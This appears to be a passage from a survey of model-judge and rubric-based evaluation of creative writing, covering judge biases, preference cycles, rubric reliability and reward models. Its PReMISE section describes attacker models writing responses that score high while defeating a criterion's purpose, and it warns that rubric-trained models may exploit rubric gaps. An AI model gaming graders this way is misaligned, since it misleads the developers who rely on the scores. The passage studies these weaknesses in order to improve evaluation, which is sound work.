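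These correlations can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality. A better test changes the wording while keeping the content fixed, as Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* They recorded which of two MT-Bench responses a judge preferred. A model then rewrote the losing response in denser, more elaborate language, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any errors. On average, the four judges switched to the rewritten response in 35.2% of cases. The judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, older than most of those in the 21-judge study.

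A leaderboard can adjust for a known bias. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares each model with a fixed baseline, has a version that corrects for response length. Xu and colleagues found that this correction raised its rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 81.4% to 95.0%. But the human ranking had itself been adjusted for style, so some of the improvement may come from correcting both rankings in similar ways.

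### Forced winners

Norman and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with people's. On MT-Bench, each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, can explain only part of this gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. If two verdicts were equally common, correcting 84.9% for chance would give about 0.70. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, whereas kappa appears to include them. Much of the remaining gap may therefore come from pairs where people saw no clear difference and the judge picked a winner.

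Tripathi and colleagues tested this tendency directly. They wrote prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as a set number of paragraphs, and used a program to confirm that both responses to each prompt followed all three. They asked the judges to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie. When the judges compared the two responses, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

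Scores were also more robust than pairwise preferences when Tripathi and colleagues made losing MT-Bench responses more assertive, elaborate or flattering. On average, these changes reversed about 35% of the pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by the scores. When they made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply in the pairwise ranking.

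The scores distinguished responses that broke the formatting instructions, so their stability was not simply due to insensitivity, as it would be if the judge gave every response a 5. An assertive tone hardly affected the scores' accuracy but substantially reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when the response broke only one or two of the instructions.

These results seem to contradict JudgmentBench, where comparison worked better. The two studies are consistent if comparison magnifies every visible difference, whether or not it matters. That would help when the differences reflect quality, as Yang and colleagues intended, but hurt when only the tone differs. An assertive tone is irrelevant to whether a response has the required number of paragraphs, but it may be a story's main strength, so in creative writing it is often unclear which case applies.

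*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined how stable such close verdicts are. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same pair of good responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts were reversals, meaning they went against the judge's own majority. About half the tasks had almost no reversals, but 28% had a reversal rate above 20%, and one reached 56%. (A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also call a tie.) Since Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses, some of the reversals reflect position bias rather than random variation.

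The same judges scored the two responses almost identically, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that forced comparison can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences in quality. That is one explanation, but both responses averaged above 9, which left little room on the scale for a gap. A judge that picks the same response 50 times out of 50 may be responding to a real difference that its scores could not show, or it may have a consistent bias.

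Repeating the comparison removes some of the noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and it took 11 repetitions to reach 95%. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) to zero reduced the reversal rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. But repetition only shows what a judge usually prefers. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority in 5 of 20 cases.

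Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Five judges that all favour longer stories will outvote a better judge without making the result more accurate. For that reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability, alongside accuracy and bias.

Switching from pairwise preferences to scores would not remove the noise. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that model judges' scores varied so much between runs that they were "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

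### Circular preferences

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each item a single score, so it cannot represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval by taking three models' responses to each instruction and having a judge compare every pair in both orders.

GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models being compared were of similar ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23%, which is barely more consistent than chance, since deciding each of the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Both judges are old, but Tripathi and colleagues also found cycles with other judges, in 10.8% of cases for a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a larger one.

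Position bias causes some of the cycles. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the verdicts from both orders instead of choosing one order at random reduced cycles by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained among instructions where the order made no difference to any verdict, perhaps because the judge weighed different qualities in different comparisons. It might prefer A to B for its plot, B to C for its style, and C to A for its humour.

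Changing the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist slightly reduced circular preferences, while asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles. Allowing ties made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025) notes these limited gains and instead tries to remove cycles from the data used to train model judges.

Cycles matter most when a benchmark compares every model with one baseline, because a model's rank can then depend on which baseline the designers chose. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once, and only four kept the same rank in every ranking. Comparing every model with every other and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula removes the dependence on a single baseline. With both methods corrected for length, this raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is small, so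 the choice of baseline seems to affect individual ranks more than the overall order.

A human panel's majority votes can form a cycle even when every reader is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The panel then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. An auditor needs the original votes to tell whether a cycle comes from an inconsistent judge or a divided panel, since the fitted ratings look the same in both cases.

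### What a preference can tell an auditor

The votes in a pairwise benchmark show which output people or models favoured, by how much, and how consistently. An auditor can use them to find pairs whose recorded winner is unsafe to treat as ground truth because it changes with the order of the outputs, the wording of the instructions or the choice of judge.

Pairwise votes show which output readers prefer, but not whether either is good. Even if 25 readers all prefer one lighthouse story to another, both may be too dull to publish. In the Bradley-Terry formula, adding 5 to every rating leaves every prediction unchanged, so a rating has meaning only relative to the others. A fixed reference, such as the human expert's work in GDPval, can supply a standard, but the result then depends on how good that reference is.

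Pairwise comparison can also hide faults in the task, because anything that affects both outputs equally doesn't change the vote. This usefully removes the effect of a strict reader, but it also hides the effect of a bad prompt. If both stories break a length limit that the prompt left out, the vote will look normal, whereas marks out of ten might be suspiciously low.

A pairwise vote also doesn't show why readers preferred one text. A vote of 11 to 6 could reflect a better ending, a longer text or a page missing from the losing story. Readers can explain their choices, but they may not know what influenced them. The length reversal in JudgmentBench is a more dependable way to find out, because researchers tried to change only the length and then asked the same people again. They couldn't be sure, however, that nothing else had changed.

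When a model judge gives both an overall verdict and verdicts on separate criteria, an auditor can check how well the criterion verdicts explain the overall one. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of this, called schematic adherence, in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. A low value means that something outside the stated criteria is driving the judge's overall verdicts. This check is impossible without separate criteria, which Yang and colleagues see as a reason to keep using rubrics, even though their own recovered the intended order poorly.

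## Grading against a written rubric

A grading rubric is more transparent than a comparison between two stories because anyone who reads it can see what earns points. A judge who compares two stories can pick a winner without giving a reason.

### From criteria to a score

The rubric's author gives each criterion a weight, with negative weights for faults. A model judge then decides which criteria the story meets, and a formula turns its verdicts into a score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present open-source software that works this way. For yes-or-no criteria, it calculates

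score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights),

and counts any negative result as 0. If a rubric lists only faults, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault found.

Here is a small rubric for the lighthouse task, applied to two stories.

| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper is the central character | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| The ending follows from earlier events | +2 | No | Yes |
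| The story relies on stock phrases | −2 | No | Yes |
| Total points | | 3 | 3 |
| Score (total divided by 5) | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose 100 readers compare the two stories and 80 prefer A. The two stories tie under the rubric, even though every verdict in the table is correct.

The weights may be wrong. If readers dislike stock phrases more than the rubric's author assumed, a penalty of 3 points would lower B's score to 0.4 and put the stories in the right order. Or readers may have liked something the rubric leaves out, such as A's humour. In that case, the larger penalty would get this pair right for the wrong reason and might get other pairs wrong. No choice of weights can separate two stories that receive the same verdict on every criterion.

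### What an auditor gains

Auditors like rubrics because, unlike a panel's unwritten tastes, a rubric gives the task a pass condition they can read. They can check whether a criterion penalises something the prompt allows, whether two criteria contradict each other, and whether a second judge reaches the same verdicts.

The auditor can also check the rules that turn verdicts into a score. Suppose story A's last page is missing, so the judge can't tell whether the ending follows from earlier events. Autorubric lets the judge abstain and offers several ways to score an abstention. If the software skips the criterion, A earns all 3 of the remaining points and scores 1.0 despite the missing page. If it counts the criterion as unmet, A earns 3 of 5 points and scores 0.6.

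Combining several judges' verdicts involves a similar choice. If two of three judges think B's ending follows from earlier events, B's score stays at 0.6 under majority rule but falls to 0.2 if the judges must be unanimous.

The type of scale also affects how often a judge matches the reference label. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their software on 100 invented chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four criteria with graded levels, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. This doesn't show that yes-or-no criteria are better, because a judge has fewer ways to miss with only two labels, and the test had only one such criterion. The reference labels were themselves written by a language model, though a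 second round of labelling on 50 conversations agreed with them fairly well.

The choice of judge had the largest effect. With the same settings, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60% of the labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51% and Llama 3.1 8B 19%. Removing the worked examples from the instructions lowered GPT-5.4-nano's match rate by 2.7 points but raised Llama's by 2.1. Each setting ran only once, so the small differences may be noise, but they don't support a single best configuration.

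An auditor can check all of this without knowing what readers like. But the rubric is now the gold answer, so an auditor who compares outputs with it is assuming the rubric is correct. In the example above, the auditor would find clear criteria, accurate verdicts and correct arithmetic, but would miss the problem because only the 80–20 vote shows it, and the vote isn't part of the rubric.

### Rubrics written by people and by models

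Writing a rubric for every task is expensive, so many graders have a language model do it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of responses with human preferences recorded by earlier projects. They looked for hard pairs, including ones where the rejected response was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

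Each judge then chose between the two responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often five of the judges chose the response that people had preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
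| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Only the rubric changed, so the gap of 22 to 28 points between the last two columns comes from the criteria, not the judge's ability to apply them. Generating more criteria didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. But giving Gemini 3 Flash eight human criteria instead of two raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

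A bad rubric can reverse a verdict. In one example, a user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gives credit for asking for the rate. The model's rubric gives credit for a correct calculation, so the judge preferred a response that had made up a rate of 3%.

The benchmark probably overstates the gap on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that would mislead a judge relying on appearances. That also explains why some judges did worse than guessing.

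Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. They call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but a criterion can be reasonable even if the annotators didn't list it.

A judge can reach a bad verdict even with a good rubric. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one response failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

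It is unclear how far these results apply to fiction, since the benchmark covers chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety. Its senior reviewer also removed subjective criteria, which makes sense for a coding task, but in a story those criteria might be what readers care about most. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that yes-or-no checks may not capture quality in creative writing.

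### Whether people agree on the criteria

A study of German student essays suggests that splitting "is this good?" into smaller questions often fails to make each one easier to answer consistently. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely trained raters agreed on 370 answers to four economics tasks. Two to four people rated each answer after a training session, a trial round and a discussion of the results.

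The study gives Krippendorff's alpha for 31 measures: 27 criteria and each task's total score. Only 5 reach 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Three of those are checks that the student made a serious attempt, and the other two are total scores. None of the 23 criteria about the content or structure of the answer reaches the threshold.

Some of the low figures overstate how much the raters disagreed. On the task about pilots' pay, the check for a serious attempt has an alpha of only 0.15, although all the raters agreed on 93% of the answers. Nearly every student had made a serious attempt, and a rare label can pull alpha down just as it does kappa. Rare labels don't explain the worst result, an alpha of 0.04 for whether answers to a task about nudging people to save energy reached a clear conclusion. Raters were unanimous on only 29% of those answers, compared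 with the 25% expected if three people had tossed coins.

The total scores had alphas from 0.58 to 0.71, higher than those of most individual criteria, because disagreements about the criteria partly cancel out in the total. A rubric's total can therefore be fairly reliable even when the verdicts on individual criteria are not, which weakens the case for using those verdicts to diagnose problems.

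Baumartz and colleagues also found that replacing one person with a language model maintained or improved agreement on 91 of 103 measures across economics and medicine. This is a low bar, because they picked the best of about 50 or more combinations of model and prompt for each measure, and agreement that is already poor is easy to maintain. They point out that the result does not show whether the ratings are valid.

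Even when people apply the criteria carefully, their answers may not match their overall opinion. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which experts judged how well chatbot responses followed instructions. The experts gave each response an overall mark from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction. The share of yes answers was an imperfect guide to which response they thought better. Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two sets of scores put pairs of responses in the same order, was only about 0.53 to 0.55 between the overall marks and the share of yes answers. A tau of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no relationship.

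### How editing a rubric changes agreement

Huynh and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which changes to a rubric bring a model judge's scores closer to human scores. They used the instruction-following data and three sets of student essays, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. They gave edited rubrics only to the judges and kept the human scores the same.

Asking about each criterion in a separate request produced the clearest improvement. On the instruction-following data, this raised GPT-4o's tau with the human answers from 0.17 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.17 to 0.45. When the judges answered all the questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes". On the essays, the effect was smaller and sometimes negative.

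Adding example essays and more context helped GPT-4o on every essay criterion but didn't always help Llama. For word choice in the first set of essays, GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Splitting an overall judgment into criteria didn't reliably help either. On the instruction-following data, GPT-4o's overall marks had a tau of 0.54 with the experts' overall marks, compared with 0.46 for separate criteria.

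GPT-4o's overall essay marks matched its verdicts on separate criteria better than human overall marks matched human verdicts on those criteria (a tau of 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.59 to 0.68). Huynh and colleagues suggest that the model has a consistent understanding of essay quality. Its verdicts may instead all reflect one general impression of the essay, which would defeat the purpose of having separate criteria. The human figure would also be lower because different people supplied the two sets of human marks.

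Both judges date from 2024, so the size of these effects may have changed. A rubric edit that improves one judge's grading can worsen another's, so whoever edits a rubric has to test it again with the judge that will use it.

### Judges that err in the same places

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give a reason to be cautious about concluding that a rubric works because several judges agree when applying it. They tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared each with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 verdicts that had human labels.

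The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models and far cheaper. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, although we might expect two such different kinds of model to make different mistakes. On essays by English learners, for example, weighted kappa averaged 0.38 between judges in the group that included Jev, and 0.18 between those judges and the labels.

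The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets, 84 in all, and had three language models judge each one. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that 50% would do so by chance, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and the same human label. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors.

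A judgment counts as wrong here if it differs from the rounded average of the human ratings, so some of these errors may not be real mistakes. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as how good a learner's essay must be to earn the top mark. That would be a fault in the rubric, and every judge that relied on the text would make the same mistake. But missing conventions can't be the whole explanation, because the Decider read the same criteria and matched the essay labels almost as often as the human raters matched one another.

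A criterion is worth a closer look when all the judges agree with each other but not with the human raters. The rubric may omit something the raters knew, or the judges may share a bias.

### PReMISE: testing a rubric in four ways

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, propose a more thorough check. The researchers, at Amazon, study rubrics meant for reuse across many prompts. They treat the rubric and the judge together as a measuring instrument, since the same judge with a different rubric gives different scores. They test this instrument on four axes:

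- **Structure:** whether each criterion measures one thing, has no contradictions, can be judged from the response, is concrete enough to apply, and has a clear scope.
- **Reliability:** whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether rewording a criterion changes the scores.
- **Preference fit:** whether the rubric applies to the prompts it is meant for, and whether a judge that uses it picks the responses people preferred.
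- **Resistance to exploitation:** whether a response can earn a high score while violating the point of the criterion.

The last axis requires a deliberate attack. For each criterion, one language model writes 500 responses that try to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. For instance, if the criterion asks for claims based on evidence, the attacker can add citations that don't support the claims. A second model scores each response from 0 to 10. A third model, which isn't told the attack strategy or the score, decides whether each response that scored at least 7 is a genuine success or an exploit. The result is

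Verified Fool Rate = (exploits that scored at least 7) / (all attacks).

If 310 of the 500 attacks score at least 7 and the third model labels 232 of those as exploits, the rate is 232 / 500, or 46.4%. The denominator includes failed attacks, so if no attack scores 7 or higher under a criterion, its rate is zero, the best possible. The rate should therefore be read alongside the other axes.

Roy and colleagues applied the tests to rubrics from five earlier methods and from their own. AgentEval starts from a description of the task, and the others work from human preferences. For the PReMISE rubrics, a model lists the differences between the preferred and rejected responses in 1,000 pairs, and the software merges similar ones. For one dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 20. The table shows averages over four datasets. Judge accuracy is how often judges using the rubric picked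 the response people had preferred.

| Rubric source | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Verified Fool Rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, original | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
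| PReMISE, criteria selected by preference | 3.83 | 0.50 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, criteria rewritten | 4.39 | 0.52 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

No source is best on every measure. Auto-Rubric has the lowest fool rate and the highest accuracy, but judges who use it agree least. Its low fool rate is less impressive than it looks because, on the dataset where Roy and colleagues measured it, its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average, which gave the attacker few criteria to exploit.

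### Why agreement does not show resistance to gaming

Agreement between judges doesn't show how vulnerable a rubric is to attack. The clearest evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about how helpful and harmless a chatbot's replies are. On this dataset, judges agreed almost equally well when they used the rubrics from Inverse CAI (an alpha of 0.805) and AgentEval (0.811), but attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time against the Inverse CAI rubric and 29.5% against the AgentEval rubric.

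Judges applying a written rubric can agree because the same exploit fooled them all. Suppose the criterion is "the ending follows from earlier events", and a story ends with the sentence "Everything had been leading to this moment". Three judges may all accept that claim without checking the plot. Agreement on ordinary stories is even weaker evidence that the rubric resists exploits, since nobody wrote those stories to deceive a judge.

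Clear wording can make a rubric easier to fool. Roy and colleagues argue that the original PReMISE rubric had a high fool rate partly because its criteria were so specific that the attacker could see exactly what to imitate. Auditors also want specific criteria, because it is hard to check a response against a vague one.

### Two ways to repair a rubric

Roy and colleagues tried two repairs. The first keeps only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. Length, for example, may separate many pairs of responses, but if people prefer the longer one about half the time, it doesn't help a judge predict their choice. This selection raised judge accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

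That gain is of limited use because judges did about as well with no rubric. Average accuracy was 68.7% with no rubric and 68.5% with the selected criteria, excluding one setting in which a judge often refused to answer without a rubric. Selecting criteria therefore mostly reversed the loss of accuracy that the original rubric had caused.

This seems to conflict with RubricBench, where human rubrics greatly improved accuracy. But RubricBench used rubrics specific to each task and pairs that judges tend to get wrong without a rubric, while PReMISE used general rubrics and ordinary pairs. A general rubric may add little to the criteria a capable judge already applies.

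The second repair rewrites criteria to block the exploits the attacks found. A model can choose from seven kinds of edit, such as adding a clause that says what not to reward (headings that add no content, for example) or capping the score if the response contains a false claim. It can also make one requirement a condition for a high score, so that strengths elsewhere can't make up for failing it. For the criterion about the story's ending, an edit might read "do not give credit for a statement that events were connected unless the plot shows the connection".

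The software accepts an edit only if it lowers the fool rate without reducing reliability on a separate test set. This lowered the average fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while the alpha between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. Judge accuracy also stayed about the same, so the new criteria were not too strict to be useful. Allowing a larger drop in reliability lowered the fool rate to 29.9%, with an alpha of 0.488.

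Neither repair fixed everything. Selection left the fool rate at 43.2%, and rewriting left accuracy at 64.9%. When Roy and colleagues rewrote the selected criteria, the fool rate fell to about 38%, but alpha also fell, from 0.50 to 0.47. More than a quarter of the attacks still worked after the best of these repairs.

The fool rate depends on the third model's labels, so Roy and colleagues had three people check those labels on 42 high-scoring responses. The model labelled 22 of them as exploits, and a majority of the people agreed on 16. The model also missed 3 responses that the majority considered exploits. Some responses counted as exploits were therefore acceptable, though 42 is a small sample. The true rate could also be higher than the measured one, because a stronger attacker might find tricks that this one missed.

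### Rubrics as feedback and as a reward

Despite these problems, rubrics have advantages. A failed criterion points a developer to a specific problem in a story, which a score of 0.6 doesn't. Criteria can also reveal specific weaknesses in a judge. In the test with 100 invented conversations, the judge's verdicts on response length were right 81% of the time, but it caught only 14% of the responses that were too long, compared with 70% of those that were too short. An overall quality score would have hidden that weakness. A rubric also lets people whose work scores low see the reasons and challenge them.

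Developers can use the verdicts to improve a model's instructions. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had the small model Llama 3.1 8B write peer reviews of ten scientific papers. With one vague line of instructions, its reviews scored 0.47 on a ten-point checklist. Another model then rewrote the instructions using the list of failed criteria, and new reviews scored 0.85, about the same as with expert-written instructions (0.82). When a different model graded fresh reviews, the improvement was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74, and reviews written with the experts' instructions scored slightly higher, at 0.78.

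Rubrics can also provide a reward for training, which is valuable for tasks where no program can check the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model on prompts with an average of about seven expert-written criteria each. After 25 training steps, its average score on 81 prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Judging for the whole run cost about $12.

When a rubric supplies the reward in training, the model plays the same role as the attacker in PReMISE. It tries many responses and learns from those that score well, including any that exploit a gap in the rubric, even if nobody intends this. A gap that matters little when a benchmark grades a finished model can therefore matter a lot in training.

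It isn't clear whether this happened in the small training run. The responses became a third shorter, so the model wasn't earning points by padding them. But the largest gains were on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some failures of content and factual accuracy remained. When a different judge graded newly generated responses, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. The original gain may also be too high, because the researchers chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts. A second judge with the same rubric can't settle the question, since both judges may miss the same gap. To settle it, people would have to compare responses from before and after training without seeing the rubric.

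## Letting a model stand in for the panel on creative work

Using a new panel of readers for every model a benchmark tests is slow and expensive. The benchmark's designers can avoid most of that time and expense if a model can predict what the readers would say. They can prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge, or train a reward model on verdicts people have already given. In studies of stories and other open-ended work, some of these models agreed with people barely more often than chance, and others almost as often as two people agree with each other. Much of that variation comes from differences in the tasks the models were given.

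### Predicting votes on Reddit

Fein and colleagues used Reddit's readers as the panel for LitBench. Someone posts a prompt, others reply with stories, and readers vote each story up or down. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) also uses Reddit stories and describes a story's score as the sum of its upvotes and downvotes.

An upvote signals approval from someone who chose to read the story, but Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Correctness* that upvotes mix preference with popularity and timing. For example, an early story that 10% of 1,000 readers upvote gets 100 votes, while a later story that 30% of 200 readers upvote gets only 60. A dataset can reduce this problem by keeping only pairs in which the winning story appeared later, because a head start can't explain those wins. Other influences remain, such as an author's loyal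 followers. The rules of consensual assessment would exclude these, because judges work independently and don't know who wrote each story.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest off-the-shelf judge that Fein and colleagues tested, agreed with the readers on 73% of the 2,480 test pairs. They then trained two kinds of reward model on another 43,827 pairs: Bradley-Terry models, which give each story a score, and generative models, which write out a verdict as text. Both kinds reached 78% agreement.

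With this many test pairs, chance is unlikely to explain a five-point gain. But the reward models' training data came from the same source as the test, so they may have learned Reddit voters' habits as well as what makes a good story. Fein and colleagues also ran an online study with newly generated stories, in which the reward models' rankings matched people's preferences more closely. This suggests the models learned something in training that applies beyond Reddit's votes.

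### Pairs with no obvious faults

Ying and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench, a test that removes the easiest clues to which response people preferred. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres, including poetry, fiction and promotional writing. Twenty models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and an automatic screen discarded about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means good enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths were not very different.

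The table shows how often three kinds of model chose the response the annotators preferred. A sequence-based reward model assigns each response a single number.

| Kind of model | Number tested | Average accuracy | Range in English | Range in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-based reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% | 51.2% to 55.6% |
| Prompted judges | 14 | 53.9% | 46.4% to 68.7% | 42.0% to 62.7% |
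| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 56.8% to 81.8% | 50.3% to 73.3% |

The 81.8% that Ying and colleagues highlight comes from one generative model in one language, but they compare it with averages. They conclude that judging creative work well may require a model to reason before it decides, but the evidence is thin. The other two generative models did much worse, prompted judges with extra reasoning did no better than those without, and on LitBench the generative reward model was no better than the one that only gave scores.

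Removing pairs with obvious errors can sharply lower a judge's score. Suppose 60% of the pairs in a test contain an obvious fault, such as a story that ignores the prompt. A judge that gets 90% of those pairs right by spotting the fault, and guesses on the rest, would score 74% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). Without the faulty pairs, the same judge would score 50%. The score drops because the first test mostly measured whether the judge could detect errors, not because the judge became worse at judging stories.

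We can't attribute the whole gap between LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench to this effect, because the two tests also use different writers, readers and judges. WritingPreferenceBench still contains other clues to which response was preferred, such as length, which was only loosely matched. Its preferred English responses varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, with standard deviations of 1,802 and 593.

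Some of the detailed results also need caution. Ying and colleagues stress that models' accuracy varies widely between genres, citing a low of 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But that genre probably has only about 11 pairs, since scores such as 18.2%, 54.5% and 81.8% match 2, 6 and 9 correct answers out of 11. Two of the four sequence-based models also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error.

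The averages also hide useful differences between judges. On 1,200 pairs, a judge that guessed at random would usually score between 47% and 53%. The best prompted judge, Doubao 1.5 Pro, scored 68.7% in English, so it clearly detected something that the annotators valued. On English scripts, however, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%. The judges may share a taste in scripts that the annotators don't have, although this genre seems to have only about 23 pairs.

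The relevance of each test depends on the outputs a benchmark will contain. If weak models often ignore the prompt or write garbled sentences, a judge that detects these failures will rank the models accurately. When every model writes clean prose, the remaining differences are mostly ones of taste, and a judge's score on a test full of obvious errors is weak evidence of how well it will handle those differences.

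### A judge that gives nearly everything full marks

A judge can also fail because it barely distinguishes between stories. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 human-written stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 stories by five recent language models. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same qualities in a separate request for each, so that one score would not influence the next. These are the average scores for five of the qualities.

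| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |

The judge gave all 100 AI stories a 5 for creativity. A developer can't use those scores to find out which of the five models writes the most creative stories, or whether a new version is better than the old one. We also can't calculate a correlation with the readers' scores, because a correlation requires both sets of scores to vary.

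The scores for human stories were only slightly more informative. If the judge used only 4s and 5s, an average of 4.90 means it gave ten stories a 4 and ninety a 5. Of the 4,950 pairs of stories, 4,050 (82%) would then be ties. On these stories, Kendall's tau between the judge and the readers was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest was 0.31, for elaboration, which depends on visible features such as length and detail.

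Even a perfect judge would have limited correlations here, because each story had only about 2.2 readers. If one reader's reliability is 0.3, as in the earlier examples, the average of 2.2 readers has a reliability of about 0.49. A judge that knew exactly what readers in general thought would then have a tau of roughly 0.5. Compared with that, 0.23 is poor but not negligible, while 0.01 for surprise is no better than guessing.

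Tutone and colleagues also conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI stories. The evidence is convincing for some qualities, such as novelty, but weak for others, such as creativity. The judge rated AI stories 0.70 points higher for novelty, compared with 0.15 points for the readers. For creativity, the gap was 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. Only the judge's creativity gap was statistically significant, but that is because its scores varied so little that even a small gap was significant. The judge's true preference could also be larger than 0.10, since scores are capped at 5.

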